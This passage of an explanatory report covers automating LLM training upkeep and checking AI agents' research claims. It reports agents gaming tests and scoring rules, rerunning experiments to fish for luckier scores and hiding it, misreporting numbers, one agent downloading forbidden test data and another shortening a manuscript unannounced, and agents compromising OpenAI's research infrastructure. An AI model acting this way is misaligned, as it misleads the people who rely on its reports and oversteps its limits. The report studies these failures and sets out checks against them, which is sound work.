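3. If every machine passes, it assumes that the fault was temporary and restarts the run.
4. If the run fails again, it undoes the latest change to the training code.
5. If that doesn't help, it replays the job on small groups of machines to find one that computes wrong results.

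In 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 chips, removing a machine after a live check resolved 33 percent of failures. A plain restart resolved 23 percent, and reverting code changes resolved another 9 percent. Only about 1 percent needed the replay test.

The replay test finds a chip that makes arithmetic mistakes without reporting an error. For example, with 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, the system first replays the job on six groups of four neighbours, and the fault appears in the group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15. It then replays the job on six new groups, and the fault appears in the one with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both, so the system removes it. The method assumes that a single machine is at fault, which is usually true in ByteDance's experience.

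After removing a machine, the system has to return to a checkpoint, and the run loses the steps since the last save. If each save pauses training for $c$ seconds, failures come every $M$ seconds on average, and the program saves every $t$ seconds, the share of time lost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}+\frac{t}{2M},$$

which is smallest when $t=\sqrt{2cM}$. In ByteDance's test on 16,384 chips, a conventional save paused training for 13 seconds. At Llama 3's failure rate, the best interval would be about eight and a half minutes, and the run would lose 5 percent of its time. ByteRobust copies the model to other machines' memory while training continues, so the pause is only 0.02 seconds. The best interval then falls to 20 seconds and the loss to 0.2 percent, not counting the restart itself.

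Restarts are also quick because spare machines already have the software loaded. After a code change on 16,384 chips, ByteRobust resumed training in 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds when the whole job went back into the queue. A three-month run on 9,600 chips spent up to 97 percent of its time on productive training.

Reinforcement learning needs a different recovery system because some chips generate answers while others update the model. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a system that detects which group has failed and keeps the answers already being generated.

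Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that a run training a trillion-parameter model on about 8,000 chips lost 51 hours, a tenth of its total time. Training stopped altogether for 14 of those hours, and repeating steps after returning to a checkpoint took another 6.5. The largest loss, 18 hours, came from periods when training continued but ran slower than it should have.

The team also built its software so that repeating a step on the same hardware gives exactly the same result. After each restart, the team compared the loss on the repeated steps with the earlier values. A mismatch would have meant that the restart had changed something.

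### Stalled and slow machines

A stalled run may produce no error message for half an hour, until a communication timeout expires. The other machines are also waiting, so they look as idle as the faulty one. To find the fault, ByteRobust collects a stack trace from each process, which lists the functions that process is running. Healthy machines mostly wait at the same point in the program, so the system flags machines stopped elsewhere as possibly faulty.

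The system then removes the whole group of machines that the suspects belong to, often eight when only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept this waste because finding the exact machine would leave thousands of chips idle. In one case, the system removed six machines and resumed the run. Several days of background testing later found defective chips in two of them.

Language models can suggest causes of a slow run that a fixed health check would miss, because someone has to suspect a cause before writing a check for it. *SIGMA* (2025) describes Microsoft's training system for a new type of AI chip, on which throughput kept fluctuating. Language models suggested two causes that the engineers had not known about. Data left in memory by earlier jobs was interrupting the new one, and Python was clearing unused memory at different times on different machines. Fixing both raised average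 throughput from 85 to 98 percent of its peak.

### Loss spikes

Sometimes the best response to a loss spike is to do nothing. Microsoft's trillion-parameter model had several spikes early in training, mostly on code. They coincided with too many tokens going to a few of the model's experts. The loss recovered quickly each time without the team skipping data or changing settings.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion parameters and a monitor that responds to a spike in the loss by restarting training from a checkpoint. In one harmless case, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. In a more serious one, it rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and had not fully recovered when that attempt ended more than 400 steps later.

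Restarting didn't always help. Near step 200,520, the run went back to the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times. It got past this point only after going back to step 200,000. The model was probably already unstable at step 200,500, so each restart from there brought the problem back. During the first phase of training, the team counted 83 spikes in the training that led to the final model and 184 in attempts it discarded. Some of the 184 may be repeats of the same spike after a restart.

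The monitor mistakenly repeated a repair that had already failed. A fixed program could avoid this by going back further after two or three failures. An agent with access to the history could do the same, but the Amazon agent that kept repeating a failed experiment shows that such access isn't always enough.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also found that returning to a checkpoint didn't stop spikes from recurring. Its developers automated a different repair. When a spike occurs, the program rolls training back a short way and uses choices of expert that it computed in advance, then returns to normal training after a while. This adds almost no training time, but people first had to discover the cause and invent the repair.

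Skipping the data that causes a loss spike can make the model worse. In a test with a small model, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that ignoring 0.2 percent of tokens removed the major spikes but raised the model's overall loss. The tokens that set off spikes followed no clear pattern, so a filter couldn't reliably remove them beforehand.

A good repair can also raise the loss at first. *InfiX-V1* (2026) traces most of its spikes to low numerical precision and extreme values inside the network. When the team limited those values partway through training, the loss rose briefly, then dropped below that of the run without the limit. An agent that undid any change that raised the loss would have removed the limit too soon.

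### Errors that leave the loss plausible

A silent error can waste much more computation than a crash because training continues with the fault in place. The team behind SmolLM3 had trained the model on a trillion tokens before tracing its disappointing results to a bug. The software split each layer across several chips, and every chip had started from the same random seed. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports that the team fixed this by adding each chip's number to the seed. The change was small, but the team had to restart the run from the beginning.

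The bug wasn't visible from the loss curve alone because the model was still learning. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* reports that the team found it by carefully comparing the model's progress. Hugging Face found another silent error after pretraining, when people chatted with the model. The data-processing code had deleted every system message (instructions for how the chatbot should behave) from the training examples.

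Amazon now uses agents to look for such errors before a long run begins. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that tests each part of the training software against a trusted reference, such as the model developer's own code. In September and October 2026, it found 61 problems across five newly released models and three training frameworks. Of these, 32 were silent. They included:

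- **A missing token.** For GLM-5.3-Flash, the software left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model didn't learn when to stop.
- **Lost updates.** With one low-precision setting, 92 percent of the sampled parameters that should have changed stayed the same, because the changes were too small to survive rounding.
- **Wrong gradients.** In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, some parameters received eight times the correct gradient, the signal that tells the training program how to change them.
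- **Scrambled parameters.** The software loaded part of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with rows and columns swapped. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell as training went on.

The last run passed Amazon's test for stable training. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems occurred in runs that passed this test. The tests of separate parts were much more sensitive and detected 29 of the 32 first.

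This approach needs a reference known to be correct. The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no suitable public implementation, so the agents could not check its layers this way. Errors of judgement are even harder to catch, because no reference gives the correct data mixture or the best learning rate for a new model. In one failure at Microsoft, poorly chosen starting values for the parameters wasted 15 days of training, and the problem took 14 days to diagnose.

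Once engineers understand a failure of this kind, a simple program may be able to watch for it. The Microsoft team noticed that a model was likely to collapse if the parameters in its middle layers became much smaller than those in the layers on either side. In a later run, this warning sign appeared at step 6,000, before the loss collapsed at around step 30,000.

### Agents that read the logs

ByteRobust can resume a training run without identifying what went wrong. Finding the fault in the code takes much longer. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 428 failures on one company's training platform, where somebody had to read the logs in 90 percent of cases. Failures that went to specialists took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose.

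An agent can do much of this work. It reads the records from every machine, forms a hypothesis, picks a test that takes little compute and revises the hypothesis if the test fails. In one of Amazon's cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash trained normally on short examples but ran out of memory when some examples were as long as 4,914 tokens. The logs showed requests for hundreds of gigabytes but not which operation made them. A test on one machine reproduced the error in about three minutes, which ruled out a communication problem between the eight machines in the original run. The agent then found an operation in the code whose memory use grew faster than the length of the text. The formula for that operation's memory use gave the exact size of all 16 requests in the logs.

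The agents traced 50 of the 61 problems to the faulty code. The result is impressive, though the system's developers reported it and a person confirmed each problem. The agents also worked under useful restrictions. They chose which tests to run but couldn't change what counted as a pass, and a second agent reconstructed each finding from the original records.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more urgent case, in which a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude examined the running jobs and tested one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging flag was triggering the crashes. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days.

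The company chose this example, so it doesn't show how often Claude succeeds. The problem also suited an agent well because the crash was easy to reproduce and Claude could test each explanation quickly. An agent would have far fewer chances to test explanations for a fault that appears once a week on 8,000 chips.

Anthropic also compared models with its researchers on 129 moments from real investigations, including attempts to find out why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken a wrong turn. The models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A judge model that knew how the investigation had ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's in 51 percent of cases, and the newer Mythos Preview's in 64 percent. Choosing moments when people went wrong gave the models an advantage. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may have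 favoured suggestions from Claude models.

At Microsoft, agents look for faulty machines by comparing each machine's measurements with its past measurements and with those of other machines. The system then removes the suspected machine and checks whether the job recovers, which is a sensible test of the diagnosis. Between March and July 2025, average recovery time fell from 2.52 to 0.16 hours, and the share of hardware failures resolved without human help rose from 43 to 98 percent. Most of this improvement came in April, when the team introduced detection based on fixed rules, so the agents may account for only a small part of it.

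*SIGMA* also tested a chat assistant that answers questions about the cluster and helps diagnose failures. It answered 87.8 percent of 90 questions correctly, compared with 45.6 percent for the baseline. Such an assistant can be useful to an engineer, but about one answer in eight was wrong, so a system that acted on every answer would need another check.

The largest trial of diagnosis agents covered here concerns online services, not training runs. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 investigations by ten combinations of model and scaffold. Agents often named the right component without correctly explaining how the fault had spread. In failed investigations, they often found the decisive evidence but didn't use it. Adding checks for these common mistakes improved accuracy in all 14 configurations tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

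An incomplete explanation of a failure may be enough for replacing a machine, since the repair works as long as the agent picks the right machine. Changing the training code requires a complete explanation, because an agent that misunderstands the cause might hide the symptom and leave the fault in place.

Researchers at OpenAI already seem to rely on agents for much of their help with troubleshooting. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Better infrastructure may explain some of the decline. The figures also show only that researchers ask colleagues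 for less help, not how often an agent's fix was wrong.

### Stopping a run, and the cost of a wrong repair

OpenAI says that people still decide whether to pause a run or scale it up. This is difficult partly because a team can rarely be sure that a disappointing model has a fault. The cause might be a bug, an unlucky choice of data or an expectation that was too high, and repeating the whole run to find out would use the compute that catching failures early is meant to save.

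Suppose that restarting would cost $C$, that there is a probability $p$ that it would cure the problem, and that a cured model would be worth $V$ more to the developer. Restarting makes sense if

$$pV > C.$$

An agent can calculate $C$ from the computing records and may be able to estimate $p$ by testing the suspected fault on a small model. But $V$ depends on what the developer wants the model being trained for, how soon they need it and what else they could do with the chips.

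Restarting SmolLM3 discarded a trillion tokens of training, or about 25,000 chip-hours at the main run's average speed, worth $50,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The team still had ten times as much training ahead, so continuing with a known bug would have made little sense. Restarting Microsoft's trillion-parameter model halfway through would have discarded about 2 million chip-hours.

The reason to stop a run may also come from outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards. An agent responsible only for keeping the loss low and the chips busy would have had no reason to pause training.

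Mistakes in smaller repairs vary greatly in cost. Replacing a healthy machine costs little if a spare is ready. An unnecessary ten-minute restart on 8,000 chips costs about $2,700 at the same price, which is tolerable once but not if a monitor repeats it forty times. Diagnostic tests can also do damage. One of ByteDance's tests removed a setting that controlled the chips' clock speed, which slowed down training.

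The most damaging mistakes are repairs that appear to work. Five of the problems that Amazon's agents found occurred when a run resumed from a checkpoint, and none of the five produced an error. In one, the training program for GLM-5.3-Flash lost its count of the steps it had already taken. The loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7 percent, while normal repeats differed by no more than 0.02 percent. An automatic system would have recorded a successful restart, and the run would have continued with the wrong settings.

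## Checking that an agent's improvement is real

Suppose an agent delivers a new data filter and reports that it raises the average benchmark score by half a point. Even if the number is correct, the filter may be no better than the old one. The agent might have chosen the luckiest of many attempts, picked text that suits the test questions, or trained its model for longer than the baseline. Seven checks cover most of these cases.

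| Check | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Repeat the winning run and the baseline with new seeds | A lucky run |
| Give the baseline as many attempts as the agent had | A gain that comes only from keeping the best of many tries |
| Score both on a held-out benchmark | Choices that suit only the questions the agent got feedback on |
| Search the training data for test items | Memorised answers |
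| Compare at equal compute and equal training time | A gain that comes from a longer or slower run |
| Retest with a larger model and a longer run | A trick that works only in small trials |
| Read the logs as well as the summary | Undisclosed reruns, altered tests, numbers from the wrong experiment |

Searching the text and checking the logs take almost no computing power, so it makes sense to start with those and leave the larger model until last. Several of the errors are common enough to appear in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a catalogue of agents' mistakes that includes treating noise as a breakthrough, leaving out strong baselines and concealing failed attempts.

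### How much luck adds to the best of ten

In Curation-Bench, the data-selection test from Kang and colleagues, random selection scored 31.9 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at this task and reports the best one, which scored 32.4. If scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $k$ scores is $\mu + c_k\sigma$, and $c_{10}$ is about 1.54. For ten random selections, that gives

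$$31.9 + 1.54 \times 0.3 \approx 32.4.$$

Someone who picked examples at random ten times and kept the best result would expect to score as well as the agent, so the agent's score isn't evidence that it picks examples better than chance.

Luck raises the best score more as the number of attempts grows. The last column of this table gives the score that the best random selection would beat only one time in twenty.

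| Attempts | Expected best from luck alone | Beaten by luck one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| 10 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| 50 | 32.6 | 32.8 |
| 200 | 32.7 | 32.9 |

A score of 32.4 would be some evidence of an improvement if it came from a single planned attempt, so anyone judging a result needs to know how many attempts the agent made. The figures are approximate because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

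The most direct test is to train again with seeds that the agent hasn't used. If luck produced the 32.4, the new scores will mostly fall back towards 31.9. With $n$ runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. If the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.3, a gap of half a point is about twice its standard error after three runs of each method. A gap of a tenth of a point would need 72 runs of each to reach that ratio, and a developer may reasonably decide that such a small gain isn't worth confirming.

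Prime Intellect, an AI company, built such a test into a contest for agents, which it describes in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. In 153 runs with 18 language models, agents tried to reduce the number of steps a small model needs to reach a loss of 3.28. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on seeds it couldn't change and get an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe whose true average loss is 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries. The company had tightened its rules after agents in earlier runs manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

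The baseline has to pass the same test as the agent's recipe. A public leaderboard had accepted this baseline at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 under the stricter rule. An agent whose recipe passed at 3,240 steps had therefore saved 50 steps, not 10, so an unequal comparison can also understate a real gain. Repeated claims weaken the rule. If an agent submitted 100 recipes that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 10 percent.

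Agents that handle noise badly also throw away good ideas. In Prime Intellect's runs, weaker models rejected whole families of methods after testing them on one seed, or took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments on three seeds. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent found that the same recipe gives slightly different losses even on the same seed, because the chips' arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on the same seed can detect smaller differences with the same compute.

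### Test questions, leaks and larger models

New seeds don't help if the agent has fitted its choices to the benchmark. Bespoke Labs addresses this in AutoResearchExam, a set of 29 research tasks, by giving agents 24 hours to improve a visible score and then grading them on a hidden one. The final tests in Wang and colleagues' ParetoRSI-Gym served the same purpose. A hidden test stays useful only if developers rarely use it. If a developer keeps sending the agent back until it passes, the agent is in effect getting feedback from the hidden test.

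A search of the training data can find copied test items, but agents can get the answers in other ways. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that worked on predicting how mutations affect proteins. Although told to avoid the test data, the system downloaded some and used stored predictions that came from the download. Another agent read the records and traced this to a particular round of the research. The team went back to a checkpoint from before the download, blocked the web addresses and repeated the later rounds. They also excluded a rival system from the comparison because it had fetched the benchmark's answers from the internet.

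The larger retest catches methods like the winning programs in *Auto-Research Arena*, which did well in short trials but fell behind the starting program within an hour. Anthropic ran this kind of check on a training method its agents had found for reducing faults such as deception and flattery. The method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and the trained model behaved more safely in a separate audit based on longer conversations.

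### InnovationEval

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, had to apply several of these checks in InnovationEval, its test of whether agents can invent a post-training method that beats a strong existing baseline. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported the first results in October. For comparison, Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

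Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 per hour. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 found anything comparable to SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying methods it already knew. On a generous reading, it achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and left out improvements from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one.

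Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. Both also described their methods at length while barely acknowledging the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion, but either way the write-ups would have misled a reader who trusted them.

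Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond fabrication* that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately. This inflates the average more than submitting the best complete run would, because good luck on one dataset partly cancels bad luck on another within a run. With four datasets and equal, independent noise, it inflates the average twice as much.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its work, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. The model didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, even though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the score in the original paper, so the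 agents had trouble both finding a good idea and implementing it.

InnovationEval covers only one problem, and it sets a high bar because SDPO is a published success, while researchers presumably tried many other ideas that never became papers. The task also requires invention, which most data curation and tuning doesn't. Someone who wants a better filter or learning rate won't mind if the agent reuses a known method. But slow training and undisclosed reruns would be as much of a problem in curation and tuning as in InnovationEval.

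Agents do much better when the goal is narrower. In the contest to reduce training steps, Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap between the baseline and the human record, although no agent found a fundamentally new method. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments for a given research problem while a separate, fixed agent writes the code. It compared models with the best attempt by a human expert on each of eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Tuning a training run resembles these tasks more than it resembles inventing SDPO, so a poor result on InnovationEval is weak evidence that an agent will tune badly.

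### Numbers from the wrong experiment

InnovationEval's write-ups misled mainly by leaving things out, but agents also report numbers that don't match their own files. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. Of these 135 follow-ups, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it hadn't done or gave numbers that didn't match the records.

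The agents had usually copied a real number from the wrong place rather than invented one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. Of the 53 unsupported results, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One reported error was actually a standard deviation. Another score belonged to the baseline, not the new method, and an overhead reported as 1.57 was a time in seconds. Some agents reported the result of one seed as an average over several, which would make the check for luck useless.

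A reviewer has to find out which run produced the reported number. Searching the files for the number isn't enough, because it is usually there even when the result is unsupported. In the same study, such a search accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported results.

The problem varies greatly between agents. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 117 papers by three older agents and found results that contradicted the files in 5 percent of Codex's papers, 31 percent of Claude Code's and 77 percent of Kimi Code's. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Opus 5.5 on four and the other six agents on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work. But a second judge, using Opus 5.5, also found the papers by OpenAI's models the cleanest in a sample of 30.

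Some agents report their work honestly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a review of all the model calls and code behind two agent-written papers. The reviewers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results were negative.

Curation and tuning leave less room for misreporting than a full research paper does, because a fixed program measures the score and a developer can take the number directly from its output. The agent's notes are still worth reading because they can reveal how it got that score. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports four incidents in which agents gamed their scoring rules. In two of them, the agents had described the trick in their own reports before the person in charge noticed it in the scores.

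### Agents as reviewers

Logs from a long search can run to millions of lines, so developers increasingly have agents read them. This works well if the records are complete and easy to search. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a research report, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an agent to find the false ones. The agent's F1 score was 0.965 out of 1 with the full records and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.667, so the agent probably flagged very few without the records.

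The agent did worse on the files of two other research systems, where the evidence was scattered. One report had been altered to remove a warning that the same data had been used both to choose the model and to measure it. All three auditors missed this version of the best-of-ten error. The experiment also tested only contradictions between a report and its records. An agent can find those by comparing the two, but it may not notice that an experiment was badly designed.

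Reviewers who see only the finished text tend to give higher scores. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic reviewer that reads the paper but not the code. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above its average of 5.42 for human submissions to a leading AI conference. When other agents reviewed the papers with access to the code and logs, the average fell by 0.85. The text-only reviewer also recommended accepting 52 percent of a sample of human papers that the conference had rejected.

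Simple programs can be stricter than language models on narrow questions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that compares the words around a reported number with the labels in the result files. It also checks whether slightly different numbers fit equally well, which would suggest that the match is a coincidence. The program accepted 13 percent of the unsupported results, while Opus 5.5 accepted 36 percent. But it confirmed only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were sound. On claims the team hadn't used for tuning, the program and the model both accepted 52 numbers, and 51 of them were correct.

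Adding more agents may not help much. In the sample of 30 papers, Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity and GPT-6 Astra passed 6, so the pass rate depended heavily on the judge. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a finding that a panel of nine model judges can be worth only about two independent votes, because similar models miss the same errors. Fixed requirements may help more. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks although none of the results had been verified. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only when the system required evidence before accepting a claim.

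### What checking costs in human time

People also need help with this work. Queen and colleagues planted errors in a paper and gave eight people an hour to find them. The four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, while the four who also had the full records and an agent to search them found 3.5 each. The difference is large, though the groups were tiny. Of the 33 problems that the group with the agent reported, 19 matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real faults, and others were probably false alarms that would take someone time to dismiss.

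Clear records can save more checking time than a faster reader can, because they let a program confirm more of a paper's numbers. The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran through their program contained an average of 147 checkable numbers. If the program confirms a quarter of them and a person spends two minutes on each of the rest, one paper takes nearly four hours. The program confirmed 76 percent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, and at that rate the work would take a little over an hour.

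In some projects, people already can't check everything that agents produce. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that its agents produced work faster than its authors could review it. Another project generated 86 papers, and people read only 33 of them. For Owen and Bye, the need to check each result carefully reduces the value of using agents for research.

Checking should be less work in curation and tuning, because an agent may try 200 filters but a developer adopts only one. Programs can repeat the run that used that filter, search its data for test questions and compare the training times. A person then has to read the relevant logs, judge whether the comparison was fair and decide whether a larger test is worth the compute.

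Researchers can set up much of this checking before the agent starts. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of decision-making programs, agents helped design, run and analyse the experiments. The researchers fixed each experimental plan before anyone ran its seeds, and tested every analysis script on cases with known answers before using it on the real results. A program then compared each number in the paper with the log files. These checks caught two errors, one of which was that an agent had shortened the manuscript without telling anyone. The researchers still reviewed every design and result themselves.

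## How much of this work AI companies have handed over

Published experiments usually make clear which decisions the agent made and which ones people made. The companies that train the largest models disclose much less. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released figures on how their researchers use agents, but these cover AI research as a whole, and neither gave a separate figure for data curation or hyperparameter tuning.

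*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases from companies. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, adds that such releases favour successes and that an agent's contribution is hard to compare with the human effort around it.

### Agent hours at OpenAI

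By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that agents ran for 24.8 hours for each eight-hour day a person worked. The count includes agents that other agents started. Before June, the organisation's agents had run for fewer hours in total than its people worked.

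*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI measured only how long the agents ran. An agent that spends six hours on a hopeless idea adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours fixing a serious bug.

Use is also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot since 2025, so agents may explain only part of the rise.

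The company also measured how much help agents need. An agent sorted researchers' requests by how long a person would take to complete them, and judged whether the work had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

That figure doesn't distinguish a small correction from a complete change of plan. It also leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Those may well include work where good and bad results are hard to tell apart, such as choosing between two data mixtures that score about the same. Agents may need more help with that kind of work.

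On this basis, OpenAI claims to have an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Code and experiments at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before early 2025. This share is measured in lines, so a line in a routine test counts the same as a line that changes how a model learns. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

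Another of its figures is closer to tuning. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness tests. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

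The comparison between models is more informative than the number 52, because the possible gain depends on how slow the starting code is. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speed-up for real training. The task also gives much quicker feedback than a search for better data, because the model can measure a change in speed almost immediately and use the tests to check whether the program still works.

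Anthropic has also tried handing over a whole research project. It asked agents to find a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, much as winning programs from short tuning trials fell behind in longer runs.

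Anthropic's evidence on judgement is weaker. In the test on moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview's next step won 64 percent of the time. It repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

Together, the two results give a rough idea of whether a model should make these choices alone. Suppose that every decision resembled one of the two sets, and that researchers go astray in a share $p$ of them. The model would choose better than the researcher more than half the time only if

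$$0.64p + 0.20(1-p) > 0.5,$$

which requires $p$ to be above 68 percent. Few researchers are wrong that often, so a model of this quality would be more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement.

### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Figures for code or agent hours can't show which parts of the job agents now do. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) therefore lists more than sixty tasks that people carry out at AI companies. The O*NET in the title is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks. Economists use it to study automation, but its entries are too broad to show which parts of AI R&D agents do. One task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

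Epoch AI's list has six categories: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running things, analysing results and communicating them. Dataset work falls under building. Running includes monitoring, which covers watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems as they emerge and correcting the run. Hyperparameter tuning has no separate category and is probably spread over design, running and analysis.

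Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. The last column of this table illustrates the scale using the example of building a data filter.

| Rating | Epoch AI's meaning | What it would mean for a data filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing | An engineer does everything |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up | The engineer asks which cut-offs other teams have used |
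| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | A model writes helper scripts, and the engineer reviews every line |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction | An agent builds the filter that the engineer described |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request | An agent designs and tests several filters, and the engineer approves one |
| 5 | Does everything with little or no human involvement | An agent notices that the old filter is weak and replaces it |

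On this scale, the agents in *AutoData* and Curation-Bench would probably earn a 4, because they turned a goal into a finished selection of data within limits that people had set. The rating measures how much of a task AI does, not how well it does it, so an agent whose selection barely beats a random one could still get a 4.

Epoch AI calls its ratings subjective. It compiled the list from earlier research and brainstorming, published it in June and invited corrections. Some highly automated work would also get a low rating on its scale. For example, conventional software such as ByteRobust restarts most crashed runs without help from a person or a language model, so AI adds little to that task.

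OpenAI has since used the same categories to sort the text that its researchers' agents generate. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Monitoring runs and giving technical help were among the categories that grew notably, and the growth in technical help fits with the decline in requests to human colleagues for technical support. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the text.

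However, the amount of text an agent produces is a poor measure of its influence. An agent that monitors a training run for a week may produce millions of tokens, while a decision to abandon a dataset takes one sentence. The small share of text devoted to planning is good evidence that researchers rarely ask agents for long plans, but weaker evidence that agents have little effect on researchers' decisions, since a researcher who reads an agent's analysis of an experiment may follow it.

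The best available ratings by people who did the work still come from the much smaller ZGCM project, whose contributors rated AI as more independent at running and monitoring experiments than at cleaning data. OpenAI's growing use of AI for monitoring is consistent with those ratings, but the company has published nothing comparable on data work.

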